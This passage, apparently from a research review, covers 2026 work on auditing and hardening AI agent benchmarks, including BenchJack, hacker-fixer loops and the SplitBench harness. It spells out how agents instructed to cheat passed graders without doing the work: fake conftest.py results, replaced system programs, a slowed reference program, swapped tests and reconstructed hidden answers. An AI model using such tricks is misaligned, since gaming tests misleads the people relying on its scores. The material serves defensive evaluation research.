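A person therefore has to confirm each finding before anyone acts on it, and a false finding can look convincing. In Toolathlon, a benchmark of tasks involving many tools, one task requires the agent to find sources for a list of AI models and prefer official sources. The auditor reported that for Stable Diffusion 1.5 the grader accepts only an unofficial copy of the code on a user's personal page. It cited the exact lines and explained why an agent that followed the instructions would fail, but the human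 reviewer disagreed.

Acting on a false finding makes the benchmark worse, because removing a hard but fair task makes it easier and loosening a correct test lets wrong solutions pass. Wang, Bianchi and colleagues also warn that someone could selectively drop flagged tasks to raise a score. They publish the evidence for every finding so that others can dispute the findings, and they have not published a cleaned leaderboard.

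### Several models on the same task

BenchGuard, a tool that appeared a few weeks before Auto Benchmark Audit, uses a simpler method. Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Benchmarks?*, give a model all the parts of a task in one prompt: the instruction, the reference solution, the grading script and the environment's settings. The model works through each part, compares the parts with one another, and then merges any findings that a single fix would resolve. It also gives its confidence in each finding, but these values aren't calibrated, so a confidence of 0.8 doesn't mean that 80% of such findings are real.

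The tool is based on the idea that benchmark authors become attached to their own solutions. Someone who has already solved a task may not notice that the instruction leaves out a choice the solution depends on, but a reader who compares the instruction with the solution can spot the omission.

BenchGuard found 12 defects in ScienceAgentBench, a set of 102 data-analysis tasks that its creators and nine subject experts had already reviewed over several rounds. The creators confirmed all 12. In one task, the instruction names a file of heart recordings sampled at 1,000 hertz, but the reference solution reads a different file, sampled at 100 hertz. In another, the agent has to list drugs in SMILES, a notation that writes a molecule's structure as text, but the grader checks for the name "Foscarnet", so an agent that followed the instruction would fail.

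Those 12 defects aren't a fair test of recall, because BenchGuard's own audit found them. BixBench, a bioinformatics benchmark, is a better one. Independent experts had already reviewed 50 of its tasks and revised 17, and Tu and colleagues separated the revisions into 24 distinct issues. They then ran five models from three companies on the 50 tasks.

The best single model, Claude Opus 4.6, matched 13 of the 24 issues exactly (54.2%), and the five models together matched 20 (83.3%). The audit took less than 12 minutes and cost under $15. Different models evidently overlook different issues, so paying for more than one is worthwhile.

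The drawback is that the five models produced 383 findings for 50 tasks, including many duplicates. Keeping only the issues that at least three models had matched would shorten the list but also lower recall to 11 of 24. Tu and colleagues instead sorted through the 272 findings that matched none of the experts' revisions. After merging duplicates, they had five groups of probable inconsistencies. The sorting took under an hour, or about 13 seconds per finding, which is enough time to discard weak findings but not to verify a difficult one.

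The experts had missed problems too. One reference solution silently drops two samples that the instruction never mentions. All five models flagged this, but the experts' revisions don't include it. Tu and colleagues suggest the solution's author had a scientific reason for dropping the samples, but an agent that kept them would still have followed the instruction.

Wang, Bianchi and colleagues ran their own tool, Auto Benchmark Audit, on the same 50 tasks with the same model, Claude Opus 4.6. It matched 15 of the 24 issues, two more than BenchGuard, and half of its findings matched an expert's revision, compared with 39% for BenchGuard. A difference of two issues is too small to show that an auditor with tools is better than a single prompt. Adding four more models to BenchGuard made a larger difference, but nobody has tried this with Auto Benchmark Audit.

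Evidence from agents' attempts helped BenchGuard more on ScienceAgentBench than on BixBench. On ScienceAgentBench, the auditor received the complete program an agent had written, and Opus 4.6's recall rose from 83.3% to 91.7%. On BixBench, it received only a summary of each attempt, and recall fell for two of the five models.

### What the auditor is asked to look for

An audit's results also depend on the question in the prompt. One researcher gave Claude Opus 4.5 the instruction, files, reference solution and tests for each of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, and had it rate from 1 to 5 how well the tests covered the task. It rated 15 tasks 3 or lower. The researcher checked these by hand, found real weaknesses in ten, judged two to be false alarms, and lacked the expertise to decide on the other three.

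In fix-git, the task with the lowest rating, the agent has to recover lost changes to a website and merge them into the main version. A folder in the container already held the finished files. An agent could pass by copying them, because the tests compared only file contents and didn't check for a merge. This leak remained after the Terminal-Bench team's own review.

Auto Benchmark Audit missed it as well, even though it had transcripts to read. Its instructions centre on whether a competent developer could pass, and one can easily pass fix-git. Asking about test coverage makes the model look for wrong work that might pass. The two audits also used different models, so the prompt may not fully explain the difference. A maintainer could cheaply run both prompts.

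In the single-prompt audit, the model wrongly flagged the tests for extract-moves-from-video because they accept an answer that is only 90% correct. The task's instruction states that threshold, so anyone who compared the finding with the instruction could reject it in a minute.

*AgentSuite* (2026), a paper from the ICML machine-learning conference, extends the comparison to the agent's tools. Its auditing pipeline, COBA, treats a task as a set of linked parts: the user's request, the tools and environment, the expected answer or actions, and the scoring rules. It uses fixed rules and a language model to look for mismatches between the parts. The paper reports that COBA closely matches expert reviewers.

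Tools need this attention because an agent usually learns about its environment only through them. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (2026) examines whether benchmark tools do what their interfaces describe. In MedAgentBench, which tests agents on medical records, an agent that submits a change receives the message "POST request accepted and executed successfully", but no code in the benchmark makes the change. The maintainers chose this design and documented it, but not in anything the agent reads. The grader for these tasks relies on the message instead of checking the record.

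To find out which scores such a false message affects, an auditor has to trace the grading code to the values it uses. Comparing the instruction with the tests would reveal nothing in MedAgentBench, because both are written as if the tool works.

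## Do patches hold when an attacker tries again?

The most direct way to test a repair to a benchmark is to attack the benchmark, patch it against that attack and attack it again. Several research teams did this in 2026 with AI agents as the attackers, telling them to pass tasks without doing them. Patches nearly always stopped the exploit they were written for, but they often failed when the attacker looked for a new one.

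### How BenchJack builds an exploit

BenchJack, the automated attacker by Wang, Li and colleagues, takes a coding agent through three stages. In *reconnaissance*, the agent reads the benchmark's code to work out how a run starts, how the grader scores it, and where the grader takes in anything the tested agent controls. In the *flaw scan*, it checks the benchmark against the eight flaw classes and records each flaw's location, severity and affected tasks. In *exploit construction*, it writes a program that replaces the tested model and tries to score as high as possible without doing any tasks. It runs the program, looks at the tasks that still fail, and revises its approach until it can't raise the score further.

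Audits by inspection produce many findings that turn out to be wrong. The last stage avoids this problem because a high score from a program that solved nothing is hard to dispute.

An exploit may use only what an agent could see and do in a normal run, because the score would mean little if BenchJack could simply edit the grader. The exploit must start the benchmark in the official way, work through the usual scaffold or a minimal one, and not change the benchmark's files before the run begins. It also can't depend on a mistake in the user's configuration.

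BenchJack reported 219 flaws in the ten benchmarks. It achieved near-perfect scores on every benchmark except AgentBench, a mixed collection of tasks. Its exploit there worked on 300 of the 903 tasks, all of them database tasks.

The near-perfect scores on MLE-bench and WebArena may overstate what a tested model could achieve. BenchJack's MLE-bench exploit downloads the original competition data and reconstructs the hidden answers, even though BenchJack's instructions forbid downloading files to cheat. On WebArena, the program that stood in for the agent also answered the grader's calls to a language-model judge, which an ordinary agent couldn't do. Wang, Li and colleagues also acknowledge that real models might find some of the exploits hard to construct.

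### One round of patches

In the patching trial, a second coding agent, the defender, used the working exploit and the list of flaws to patch the benchmark's code. The original exploit's success rate then fell to near zero on almost every benchmark. After each patch, BenchJack audited the benchmark again from the beginning and tried to build a new exploit.

| Benchmark | Tasks passed by first attack | Tasks passed by new attack after one patch |
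|---|---|---|
| FrontierSWE | 100% | 100% |
| MLE-bench | 99% | 99% |
| Terminal-Bench | 100% | 95% |
| SkillsBench | 90% | 90% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 100% | 80% |
| NetArena | 99% | 69% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 100% | 23% |
| AgentBench | 33% | 15% |
| OSWorld | 100% | 8% |
| WebArena | 100% | 6% |

The patches cut the rate by more than half on only the last four benchmarks in the table. A maintainer who checked the patches by rerunning the old exploit would have concluded that nearly all ten benchmarks were fixed.

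AgentBench improved after the patch closed the flaw in its database tasks, but all 135 tasks that the new attack passed belonged to a group of operating-system tasks that the first exploit hadn't affected. In the first attack, BenchJack had stopped at the easiest exploit it could find, so the first attack rate did not capture everything that could be exploited.

Several patches failed because they blocked only one form of an attack. On SkillsBench, a set of coding tasks, the defender deleted suspicious files below a certain size, so BenchJack made its files larger. On SWE-bench Verified, the defender rejected submissions that contained a file name from a list of dangerous ones, so BenchJack ran its code from a file with an ordinary name.

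Terminal-Bench had a more careful patch. The harness surrounded the test output with random markers that the agent couldn't predict, and the grader ignored everything outside them. But the agent had administrator rights in the test container, so it could replace a system program that the harness used to run the tests. The replacement printed a false pass between the genuine markers.

### Bugs and design choices

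Wang, Li and colleagues explain the difference between the benchmarks by distinguishing bugs from design choices. A bug is a local mistake that a local change can correct. AgentBench's grader, for example, ran part of the agent's answer as code. The defender replaced that step with one that only reads data, and the new attack couldn't run code there.

Patching the code can't fix a benchmark whose design puts the agent and the grader in the same container and gives the agent administrator rights, because the agent can change or bypass any protective script. FrontierSWE, a set of very long programming tasks, has this design, and its patch made no difference to the attack rate.

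Across the ten benchmarks, the best predictor of whether a patch held was whether the grader's data came from a different user account, process or container than the agent's. SWE-bench Pro's patch moved toward this separation by interpreting the test logs outside the container, making the grader's working folder read-only and cutting off the network. The new attack passed none of the 465 non-Python tasks, but it passed 171 of the Python tasks (about 64%) because the grader still relied on test logs that the agent's code could influence.

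MLE-bench is an exception to this rule. Its patch removed the private answers from the agent's container and moved grading elsewhere, but the new attack still passed 74 of the 75 tasks. Although separation stops an agent from tampering with the grader, it didn't help here because the answers could be worked out from public data.

Wang, Li and colleagues then patched and attacked the four more promising benchmarks for two more rounds. After three rounds, all four were under 10%, and WebArena and OSWorld were at zero. This is strong evidence that repeating the process helps when a benchmark has a sound design. However, zero means only that BenchJack found no further exploits, and another attacker might find some.

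The trial also measured only attacks, so it doesn't show how many honest solutions the patched graders would reject. In some OSWorld tasks, for example, the grader took the expected answer from the same machine that the agent controlled. The patch gives every agent a score of 0 on those tasks, even one that does the work. Other OSWorld tasks are impossible, and the right response is to say so. The patched grader accepts that response only after the agent has taken at least three other actions, so an agent that recognises the problem and says so immediately will fail. BenchJack beat this check by waiting three times before it gave up. The patches may therefore have lowered OSWorld's attack rate partly by replacing false passes with false fails.

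An adversarial review can look for both kinds of error. *APIFlow-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on long sequences of requests to online services, had an independent group attack its finished grader before publishing results. The group found six defects. Some let an agent pass without doing the work, but one rejected a correct solution because it returned a different success code than expected. Another required a currency unit that the agent had no way to know.

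### Flaws in single graders

BenchJack's largest exploits used parts of the harness that all tasks share. A benchmark with a secure shared harness can still have hundreds of weak graders, each with its own flaw. While reviewing tasks for one benchmark, Bercovich, Segal and colleagues (2026) noticed that agents could bypass more than 15% of the graders. They then collected such cases in *Terminal Wrench*.

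The researchers took 1,860 command-line tasks from five benchmarks and added an instruction to look for ways to pass without solving the task as intended. The attackers were Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4. More than 40,000 runs produced 395 candidate tasks. After more attacks on these, the researchers confirmed 331 as hackable and published 3,632 transcripts of successful exploits.

In 62% of the successful transcripts, the work passed the tests but contained no real logic. Other agents made up the expected output, read the answers, replaced system tools or met the wording of a requirement while defeating its purpose. Bercovich and colleagues point out that exploits specific to one task are harder to patch than flaws in a shared harness, because fixing one grader doesn't fix the others.

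One task can also have several separate flaws. In SETA, a large set of automatically generated terminal tasks, one task requires the agent to set up a virtual display that supports three screen sizes. Agents passed it with three different exploits: empty software packages, a fake display process, and a replacement for the program that reports the screen sizes. A maintainer who saw and fixed one exploit would have left the other two.

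The number of hackable tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 is uncertain. Bercovich and colleagues count 14 of the 89 tasks, and two later papers by overlapping teams give 13 and 47, even though all three papers report the same total of 3,632 exploit transcripts. The attackers couldn't read the graders' code, so a more informed attacker would probably find more hackable tasks.

The attackers didn't always cheat when instructed to. Opus 4.6 solved the task honestly in 42% of its second-stage runs, compared with 9% for GPT-5.4 and 2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. A low attack rate can therefore reflect a model's reluctance to cheat or its ability to do the task, and not only the quality of the grader.

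### Adding an honest solver

Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, added an agent to check that patches don't block honest solutions. In their loop, a *hacker* gets up to three attempts to earn full marks without doing the task. If it succeeds, a *fixer* reads the transcript and edits a copy of the grader or environment to stop the exploit. The added agent, a *solver*, then attempts the task honestly, and the loop keeps the edit only if the solver passes. Otherwise the fixer tries again with a record of what went wrong.

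The loop runs for up to ten rounds of attack and repair, but stops early if the hacker fails three times in a row. It includes only tasks whose original version the solver passed at least once in four attempts before the loop began.

One of two additions that help the hacker and fixer find more flaws is to let the hacker read the grader's code, which the outside attackers used to test the result cannot do. With the code, a weaker model can find flaws that a stronger one might otherwise discover only by a lucky guess. KernelBench, for example, calculates a program's speed-up by dividing the reference program's time by the submitted program's time. A hacker that had read the code slowed down the reference program and recorded a speed-up of more than 93,000 times. Attackers without the code never tried this in 49 attempts on the same task.

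The other addition is a shared pool of fixes. All KernelBench tasks use nearly the same grader, so they share the same flaws. A fixer working on one task can contribute its repair to the others. The final grader for the first task included repairs from 13 other tasks and none from the fixer working on that task.

### KernelBench and the missing solver

Zhong and colleagues used Gemini 3 Flash both to attack the graders and to fix them, then tested the hardened graders with stronger models. For KernelBench, they gathered 15 exploit strategies from public reports and had Gemini 3.1 Pro make 133 attacks based on them, 49 attacks without hints, and 49 honest attempts at the task. KernelBench's tasks share a grader, so they did all this on one task, matrix multiplication.

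The success rate of the known exploits fell from 62% to 0%, but the loop didn't achieve this by itself. To save time, the KernelBench experiment used the reference solution in place of a language-model solver. Along with the exploits, the fixer blocked the standard PyTorch method for submitting a custom program, which made almost every honest solution fail. The check still passed because the reference solution never uses that method.

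The researchers showed the fixer a legitimate solution that the final grader rejected and asked for the smallest change to the grader that would let the solution pass. They made the same change to the graders from earlier rounds.

| KernelBench grader | Known exploits that worked | Unhinted attacks that worked | Honest attempts that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 62% | 76% | 98% |
| Round 5, as the loop left it | 5% | 0% | 0% |
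| Round 5, relaxed | 41% | 61% | 98% |
| Final round, as the loop left it | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Final round, relaxed | 0% | 0% | 98% |

The last column has to be read with the other two because a grader that rejects everything has an attack success rate of zero. The round 5 grader seemed secure only because it rejected so much, and most of the attacks worked again once it accepted honest solutions. By the final round, the defences no longer depended on the excessive restrictions, so removing those restrictions did no harm. The final result is impressive, but a proper solver would have prompted the necessary correction earlier.

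The loop briefly corrected itself in round 11, when the fixer tested its own changes with the standard method and noticed the problem. In the next two rounds, the bad defence came back from the shared pool, which can evidently spread mistakes as well as repairs.

The 0% also comes from a limited kind of second attack. Gemini 3.1 Pro produced its programs once, and the researchers scored the same programs against every version of the grader. They reason that an attacker that can't see the grader or its verdict would submit the same program to every version. That is true for a single attempt, but an attacker that learned it had failed could change its approach.

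### Terminal-Bench and its shared containers

Gemini 3 Flash was also the solver on 77 Terminal-Bench tasks. After hardening, the success rate of unhinted attacks by Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 39% to 17%, but known exploits fell only from 50% to 39%. All eight known exploits interfered with programs or files that the grader relied on in the container it shared with the agent. Wang, Li and colleagues had found that patches couldn't secure this kind of design. The most effective exploit left a program running to replace the tests when they arrived, and it still worked in 73% of attempts after hardening, down from 87%.

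When the hacker had no access to the grader's code, the patches made matters worse. The hacker rarely tried this kind of interference, so the fixer didn't defend against it, but did add new scripts that the known exploits could use. With the attacker's honest solutions excluded, known exploits succeeded 51% of the time, up from 43%. A patch can therefore fix one flaw and create new openings for attack.

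The solver only partly protected honest work. Gemini 3.1 Pro's honest pass rate fell from 76% to 65%, so the hardened graders rejected roughly one in seven solutions that would have passed before. In one task that asks the agent to debug a statistical model, the fixer added a check on intermediate calculations. The check stopped agents from faking success, but it also rejected honest solutions that improved the model in a slightly different way.

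A single honest attempt is a weak test for such damage. If a patch wrongly rejects 30% of good solutions, a solver that always produces a good one will still pass 70% of the time, and the loop will then keep the patch. These wrong rejections can add up over several rounds.

Some tasks have no good patch. In one, the agent must erase a file by overwriting it several times. Inside the container, the result looks the same as ordinary deletion, so no test of the final state can show whether the agent overwrote the file or only deleted it. Zhong and colleagues conclude that such tasks need a different evaluation environment.

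### Separation before repair

Many members of the same team returned to the problem in October. In *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) move the grader into a fresh container before running the loop. Their software runs the reference solution and lists the files that the solution creates or changes. The harness copies only the listed files to the new container. The fixer can edit the list as well as the grader, because a list that is too broad may let altered tests or tools through along with the work.

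Each proposed patch must pass three gates. First, a language model reviews the patch and blocks it if it weakens a real check, hides the tests or changes what counts as finishing the task. The harness then replays known honest solutions, all of which must pass. Finally, a fresh solver attempts the task with only the original instruction.

These gates catch different mistakes. In one task, an agent has to build a command-line program that classifies images. A repaired version of the task accepted all 11 replayed solutions but rejected the fresh solver's program, which needed a file that wasn't on the list. The fixer added the file to the list and kept the repair's new defences.

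The main experiment used 102 Terminal-Bench tasks. GPT-5.6 Luna, a weaker relative of GPT-5.6 Sol, did the hardening, and three stronger models each made three attempts per task under every condition. An attack counted only if it earned full marks and GPT-5.6 Sol judged it a real exploit. The table gives the results for Claude Opus 5 as a share of attempts.

| Claude Opus 5 | Original | After separation | After hardening |
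|---|---|---|---|
| Unhinted attacks that worked | 69.9% | 30.1% | 12.1% |
| Attacks with known exploits as hints that worked | 95.4% | 18.3% | 5.2% |
| Attacks with the grader's code visible that worked | 99.3% | 96.1% | 63.1% |
| Honest attempts that passed | 93.1% | 94.4% | 91.2% |

Separation alone more than halved the success rate of unhinted attacks and removed most of the danger from known exploits, without harming honest work. When the loop ran without separation, attacks with known exploits still worked 82% of the time. This supports the distinction between bugs and design choices and probably explains much of the earlier loop's disappointing result on Terminal-Bench.

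Separation did almost nothing to stop an attacker that could read the grader's code, because the attacker could submit work that passed the checks without doing the task and had no need to tamper with the grader. The repairs stopped more attacks, but nearly two thirds still worked. Opus 5's attacks succeeded at least once in three attempts on 71.6% of the tasks.

The remaining unhinted attacks were concentrated in fewer tasks. If every task had the same 12.1% chance of falling to each attempt, three attempts would break about 32% of them:

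$$1 - (1 - 0.121)^3 \approx 0.32$$

The real figure was 17.6%, so a minority of tasks stayed fairly easy to exploit, while all three attempts failed on most. A maintainer could run a final round of attacks to find the weak tasks, then redesign or remove them.

Hardening lowered the honest pass rate on Terminal-Bench by about two points, much less than the 11 points in the earlier study. The three gates account for much of the difference. Without them, Opus 5's honest pass rate fell to 71.2%, and most of that drop came by the second round. Even with the gates, the drop was larger on SETA, where Gemini 3.1 Pro's honest pass rate fell from 92.5% to 84.5%.

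### One repair or many

Zeng and colleagues also tested a generous version of case-by-case repair. They collected up to 15 successful attacks on each separated task and gave them all to the fixer for a single repair, which had to pass the same gates. With the grader's code visible, Opus 5 still succeeded in 83.3% of its attacks after this single repair, compared with 63.1% after the full loop. Without hints, the rates were 24.5% and 12.1%.

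Without the gates, the single repair lowered the first of these rates further, to 72.5%, but Opus 5's honest pass rate dropped to 83.0%. The gated version is the fairer comparison with the full loop, which also used the gates.

The full loop used more computing than the single repair and cost six times as much, about $1.45 per task. The comparison therefore doesn't prove that repetition alone caused the improvement, but the loop's progress suggests that repetition mattered. After only two rounds, the attack success rate with visible code was 76.8%, below the single repair's 83.3%. It then fell more slowly, to 72.9% after five rounds and 67.0% after ten.

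Patching stopped helping sooner against attackers that couldn't see the code. The rate for these unhinted attackers was 13.1% after five rounds and 12.1% after fifteen. A maintainer with a private grader might reasonably stop after five, while one with a public grader would have more reason to continue.

One task, fixing a bug in the astronomy library Astropy, shows why it is useful to attack again after each repair. After separation, an agent could still submit its own tests in place of the real ones, so the fixer restricted which files crossed over and added tests that the agent couldn't replace. The next attack disabled a comparison function that the tests imported from another library. When the fixer wrote its own function, the hacker overwrote it. In later attacks, the hacker made up answers or ended the tests early.

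The single repair also added new tests, but it kept the borrowed function. No attack in its collection had targeted that function, because the original grader could be exploited in easier ways. When Opus 5 attacked both versions with the code visible, it succeeded in all three attempts against the single repair and in none of the three against the repeated one.

### Weaker defenders and stronger attackers

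Zeng and colleagues argue that today's models can prepare harnesses for more capable models to come. If that is right, maintainers could harden a benchmark once before release and rely on it for longer. Their results do show that a weaker model's repairs can obstruct a stronger one. On Terminal-Bench, Luna's hardening lowered the success rate of all three stronger attackers when they had no hints, and GPT-5.6 Sol's rate fell from 43.5% to 7.8%. Across Terminal-Bench, KernelBench and SETA, Opus 5 could initially exploit 295 tasks without hints. After hardening, it failed to exploit 201 of them (68%) in three attempts each.

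But three failures don't show that a task is secure. An attacker with a 20% chance of success on each attempt would fail all three attempts about half the time.

The defender's advantage came mainly from access to the grader's code, which Luna could read and the attackers in the unhinted test could not. When Luna's hacker also had to work without the code, Opus 5's unhinted success rate ended at 25.8%, little better than separation alone. When the stronger attackers could read the code too, they succeeded in 40% to 63% of their attempts on the hardened Terminal-Bench tasks. Luna, the weaker model, therefore made up for some of the gap in ability, but only when it could read code that the attackers could not.

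Access to the code made an even clearer difference on KernelBench. After separation and hardening, unhinted attacks by Sol and Opus 5 never worked, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's worked in 1.9% of attempts. When the models could see the code, Sol succeeded in 63% of attempts, Opus 5 in 81% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 44%. The 0% that Zhong and colleagues reported for this benchmark also came from attackers without the code.

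Zhong and colleagues consider attackers who cannot see the grader's code more realistic, since an agent under evaluation normally sees only the task and its working environment. That is reasonable for a private benchmark. But many graders are in public code repositories, where BenchJack read them, and a model may have been trained on them or may find them online during a run. For a public benchmark, the test in which attackers can see the code seems a better guide to what a determined agent could do.

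It is unclear how large a gap in ability the method can bridge. The earlier study used Gemini 3 Flash against Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, and the later one used GPT-5.6 Luna and Terra against models that were already available. Neither study tested the hardened graders on a model released afterwards or measured the gap on a scale that would allow a forecast. The evidence supports using the method to prepare a harness for a moderately stronger model from about the same period, but it doesn't show how the harness would fare against models two generations later.

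A more basic limit is that the loop needs an honest solver. It can check a repair only if its own model can still do the task, so Zeng and colleagues kept only tasks that Luna could solve. Luna, the weaker model, could therefore solve all 102 Terminal-Bench tasks, and Opus 5 passed 93% of honest attempts on the originals. Evaluators most need reliable graders on tasks that today's models can't solve, because those tasks will determine a stronger model's score. A solver that already fails such a task can't be used to check whether a repair has made it impossible. Replaying a human's reference solution would help, but KernelBench, where the loop had no solver, showed how much damage can escape that check.

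The loop's "robust" label is another weak guarantee. The loop applies it when the hacker runs out of successful attacks, so it partly reflects how quickly the hacker gives up. In the earlier study, a KernelBench hacker without the grader's code or the shared pool ran out after two rounds, when 52% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's known exploits still worked. In the later study, the loop labeled a KernelBench task robust after five accepted repairs, but Opus 5 then beat it by moving the calculation to a processor that the timer didn't measure. Zeng and colleagues state that the label is not a security guarantee.

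All these attack rates come from agents told to cheat, so a model that seldom cheats would produce far fewer false passes on the same harness. The rates are more useful for comparing two versions of a harness than for correcting a published score.

Maintainers can also start from what agents do on their own. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) describes a process that reviews passes in recorded runs and identifies those the agents hadn't earned. The process traces each unearned pass to the information that made it possible, repairs the benchmark, and then applies the same standard to new attempts. It misses flaws that no agent has used yet, whereas an attacker such as BenchJack can find them, along with many that no agent would have tried.

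Terminal-Bench's maintainers have adopted an earlier version of the hacker-fixer loop to look for exploits in their tasks. At about $1.45 per task, a full hardening run on 89 tasks would cost around $130, not counting some model calls and the time people spend checking the results. A maintainer could afford to repeat the run whenever a much stronger model appears, using that model as the hacker.

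## Can a harness stop agents from altering their own grade?

Giving the grader its own container made the hacker-fixer loop's repairs hold up much better, but the agent's work still has to enter that container. On most coding tasks, the grader must then run that work, and code that runs alongside the tests can change their results.

On SWE-bench, an agent can alter its own grade by adding one file to its patch. Pytest, a common program for running Python tests, automatically loads files named `conftest.py` from the project. Houlamy and colleagues describe how code in such a file can change each test's reported result to a pass, even though the tests are correct and unedited. Running the tests in a fresh container doesn't prevent this, because the file arrives with the patch.

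### Access for each part of the job

The grader wrongly trusts a list of results that the agent's code can write. A maintainer could ban the file name, but BenchJack got past a similar ban by using a different name.

Security engineers have a more general remedy, *least privilege*, which gives each part of a system only the access its job requires. *Privilege separation* applies this by splitting a program into parts with different access, so an attacker who takes over one part doesn't control the others.

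Grading can be split into two steps: running the agent's program, which requires the test inputs but not the expected outputs, and comparing the program's outputs with the expected ones, which doesn't require running the program. An ordinary test file does both in one place, next to the agent's code.

Houlamy and colleagues draw on security advice written for organisers of programming competitions, who have long had to grade programs they don't trust. Unlike a contestant, who submits one program, a coding agent leaves behind a changed environment in which almost any file could be part of the work.

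### Where current harnesses take their measurements

According to the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), its open-source evaluation framework, Inspect, runs outside the agent's sandbox and sends commands into it. The code of the scorer, Inspect's term for a grader, also stays outside, according to AISI's user guide *Sandboxing*. Only the work that the scorer requests through the `sandbox()` function runs inside. An agent confined to the sandbox therefore can't rewrite the scorer.

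However, a scorer typically tests a program by running it in the sandbox where the agent worked, among the tools and processes the agent left there. These can produce a false result even if the scorer itself is safe from tampering. The result can also be incomplete, because the built-in sandboxes keep only the last 10 megabytes of a command's output by default and don't raise an error when they cut the rest.

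Developers of Inspect benchmarks can avoid grading work in the sandbox the agent used. PaperBench asks agents to reproduce published AI research, and its Inspect version ran each agent's finished script in the agent's own sandbox. AISI's *PaperBench Scoring Design* moves that step to a fresh environment to catch accidental dependence on the old one, such as a script that works only because the agent had installed a package earlier. A fresh environment can therefore catch honest mistakes as well as tampering.

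The SWE-bench harness applies the patch in a fresh container, but it determines the result from the test log. A patch can print lines that look like passing tests, and the harness counts them as passes unless the test command itself fails. METR's Task Standard runs scoring in the agent's container, under a different user account to separate it from the agent. SWE-Lancer grades on the agent's machine.

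Harbor's *Overview* requires a task's test script to write the score to a file in the environment. In the shared mode that Terminal-Bench 2.0 uses, that environment is the agent's own container, so a program the agent left running could overwrite the score. Harbor (2026) added an optional separate mode in May. The task's author lists the files to copy, and Harbor runs the tests on them in a new sandbox, without carrying over any running programs. The author can also install the tests' software in advance, which should prevent some false failures caused by broken downloads. DeepSWE uses the separate mode, but any files in the agent's patch still enter the new sandbox.

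Harbor's newest option, the Rewardkit Worker, followed an audit of Terminal-Bench's graders in autumn 2026. It runs the agent's code inside the grader's container under a restricted account. File permissions protect the expected answers, which stay in the same container. Each task's author decides whether to use the Worker and which results to rely on. Terminal-Bench has begun to adopt it.

| Harness | Where the agent's code runs during grading | Where the verdict comes from |
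|---|---|---|
| Inspect | Usually the agent's own sandbox | A scorer outside, using results from inside |
| SWE-bench harness | A fresh container | The test log from that container |
| METR Task Standard | The agent's container | Scoring code in the same container |
| SWE-Lancer | The agent's machine | Tests on the same machine |
| Harbor, shared | The agent's container | A score file in the same container |
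| Harbor, separate | A fresh container | A score file in that container |
| Harbor with the Worker | The grader's container, under a restricted account | A grader in the same container |
| SplitBench | A fresh container for each test or group of tests | A program outside, which alone holds the answers |

### How SplitBench grades one expression

Houlamy and colleagues designed the SplitBench harness to prevent an agent from altering its own verdict. They assume that the agent may know everything about the grading except the hidden test data, such as expected answers, and a random seed that the operator chooses for each run. They also assume that the agent's code may take complete control of the container it runs in.

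In DeepSWE's abs-stepped-slices task, the agent adds stepped slices to the ABS language. When the agent stops, SplitBench compares the ABS repository with the original and captures the changed files, except Go test files and the build cache. Everything else stays in the agent's container, as with Datacurve's original harness. SplitBench then adds the captured files to a fresh copy of the original environment, builds the interpreter once and saves the result.

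SplitBench then starts a separate container from that saved copy for each test, or for each group of tests that the original benchmark runs together. The container has no network access, and SplitBench deletes it afterwards. Inside, a small program called the adapter receives the test inputs but not the expected outputs.

For one of the inputs, the adapter receives `"abcdef"[::2]`, runs it through the agent's interpreter, and returns the result, a string with the value `"ace"`. Outside the container, a trusted program called the Oracle compares this with the expected value, also `"ace"`, and accepts the match. An interpreter that ignored the slice's step and returned `"abcdef"` would fail. A patch that took over the adapter and reported that every test had passed would also fail, because the Oracle checks only values. The full task has 109 inputs in four containers, and the agent's work passes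 only if the results for all of them are correct.

The agent's code could also return data designed to break the Oracle. SplitBench therefore accepts only a single value in a fixed format, within a size limit. If the adapter crashes, runs out of time or returns malformed data, the agent's work fails. Only an infrastructure failure cancels the attempt without a verdict.

Using a new container for each test prevents a less obvious form of tampering. In Terminal-Bench's polyglot-c-py task, one file has to work as both a Python program and a C program. The original tests run the file as Python first, in the same environment as the compiled C program, so the Python code can replace the C program with one that prints the right answer. SplitBench runs the Python and C tests in different containers, so the replacement can't affect the C test.

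### Converting existing tasks

Houlamy and colleagues tried to convert all 202 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 and DeepSWE while keeping the original instructions and test conditions. One AI agent wrote each conversion and another looked for ways to break it. They converted 180 tasks (68 of Terminal-Bench's 89 and 112 of DeepSWE's 113) at a median cost of about $10 each. The whole set cost about $3,000, so some tasks cost much more than the median. These costs exclude later revisions made when the conversion rules changed, as well as the agents that coordinated the work.

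The second agent was essential. It objected to 173 of the 180 conversions, raising security concerns about 67 of them. In one case, the Oracle reserved memory based on a number supplied by the agent's code, so a huge number could have exhausted the computer's memory.

Before accepting a conversion, the researchers ran several known submissions through both graders. The reference solution had to pass, an unchanged project had to fail, and plausible but wrong solutions had to get the same verdict from both. The researchers also ran 429 attacks across all the tasks. The original graders accepted 230 of them, which shows how open those graders are to tampering. SplitBench accepted none, but this was guaranteed, because a conversion had to reject every attack to be admitted.

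To check that the conversions still graded ordinary work fairly, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol attempt the tasks under both harnesses, then ran each attempt's files through the other grader. The two graders agreed on 1,356 of 1,374 comparisons, or 98.7%. In 12 of the 18 disagreements, the agent had changed or added test files, which SplitBench ignores. In five, the tests had crashed and the original grader had counted them as passed. The last involved a program whose behaviour depended on timing.

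The comparison leaves out one real conversion error. On two tasks, SplitBench didn't grade seven of GPT's attempts because they contained a kind of file link that the conversions didn't support. Counting those as disagreements lowers the agreement rate only to 98.2%. GPT also had fewer passes under SplitBench than under the original graders, by two in the first run and by eight in the second (134 instead of 142). Some of that drop is chance, and some may come from SplitBench's tighter limits on network access and installed software.

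High agreement means that the conversion kept the original verdicts, including any wrong ones, such as passes for bad work.

### Attacks by informed agents

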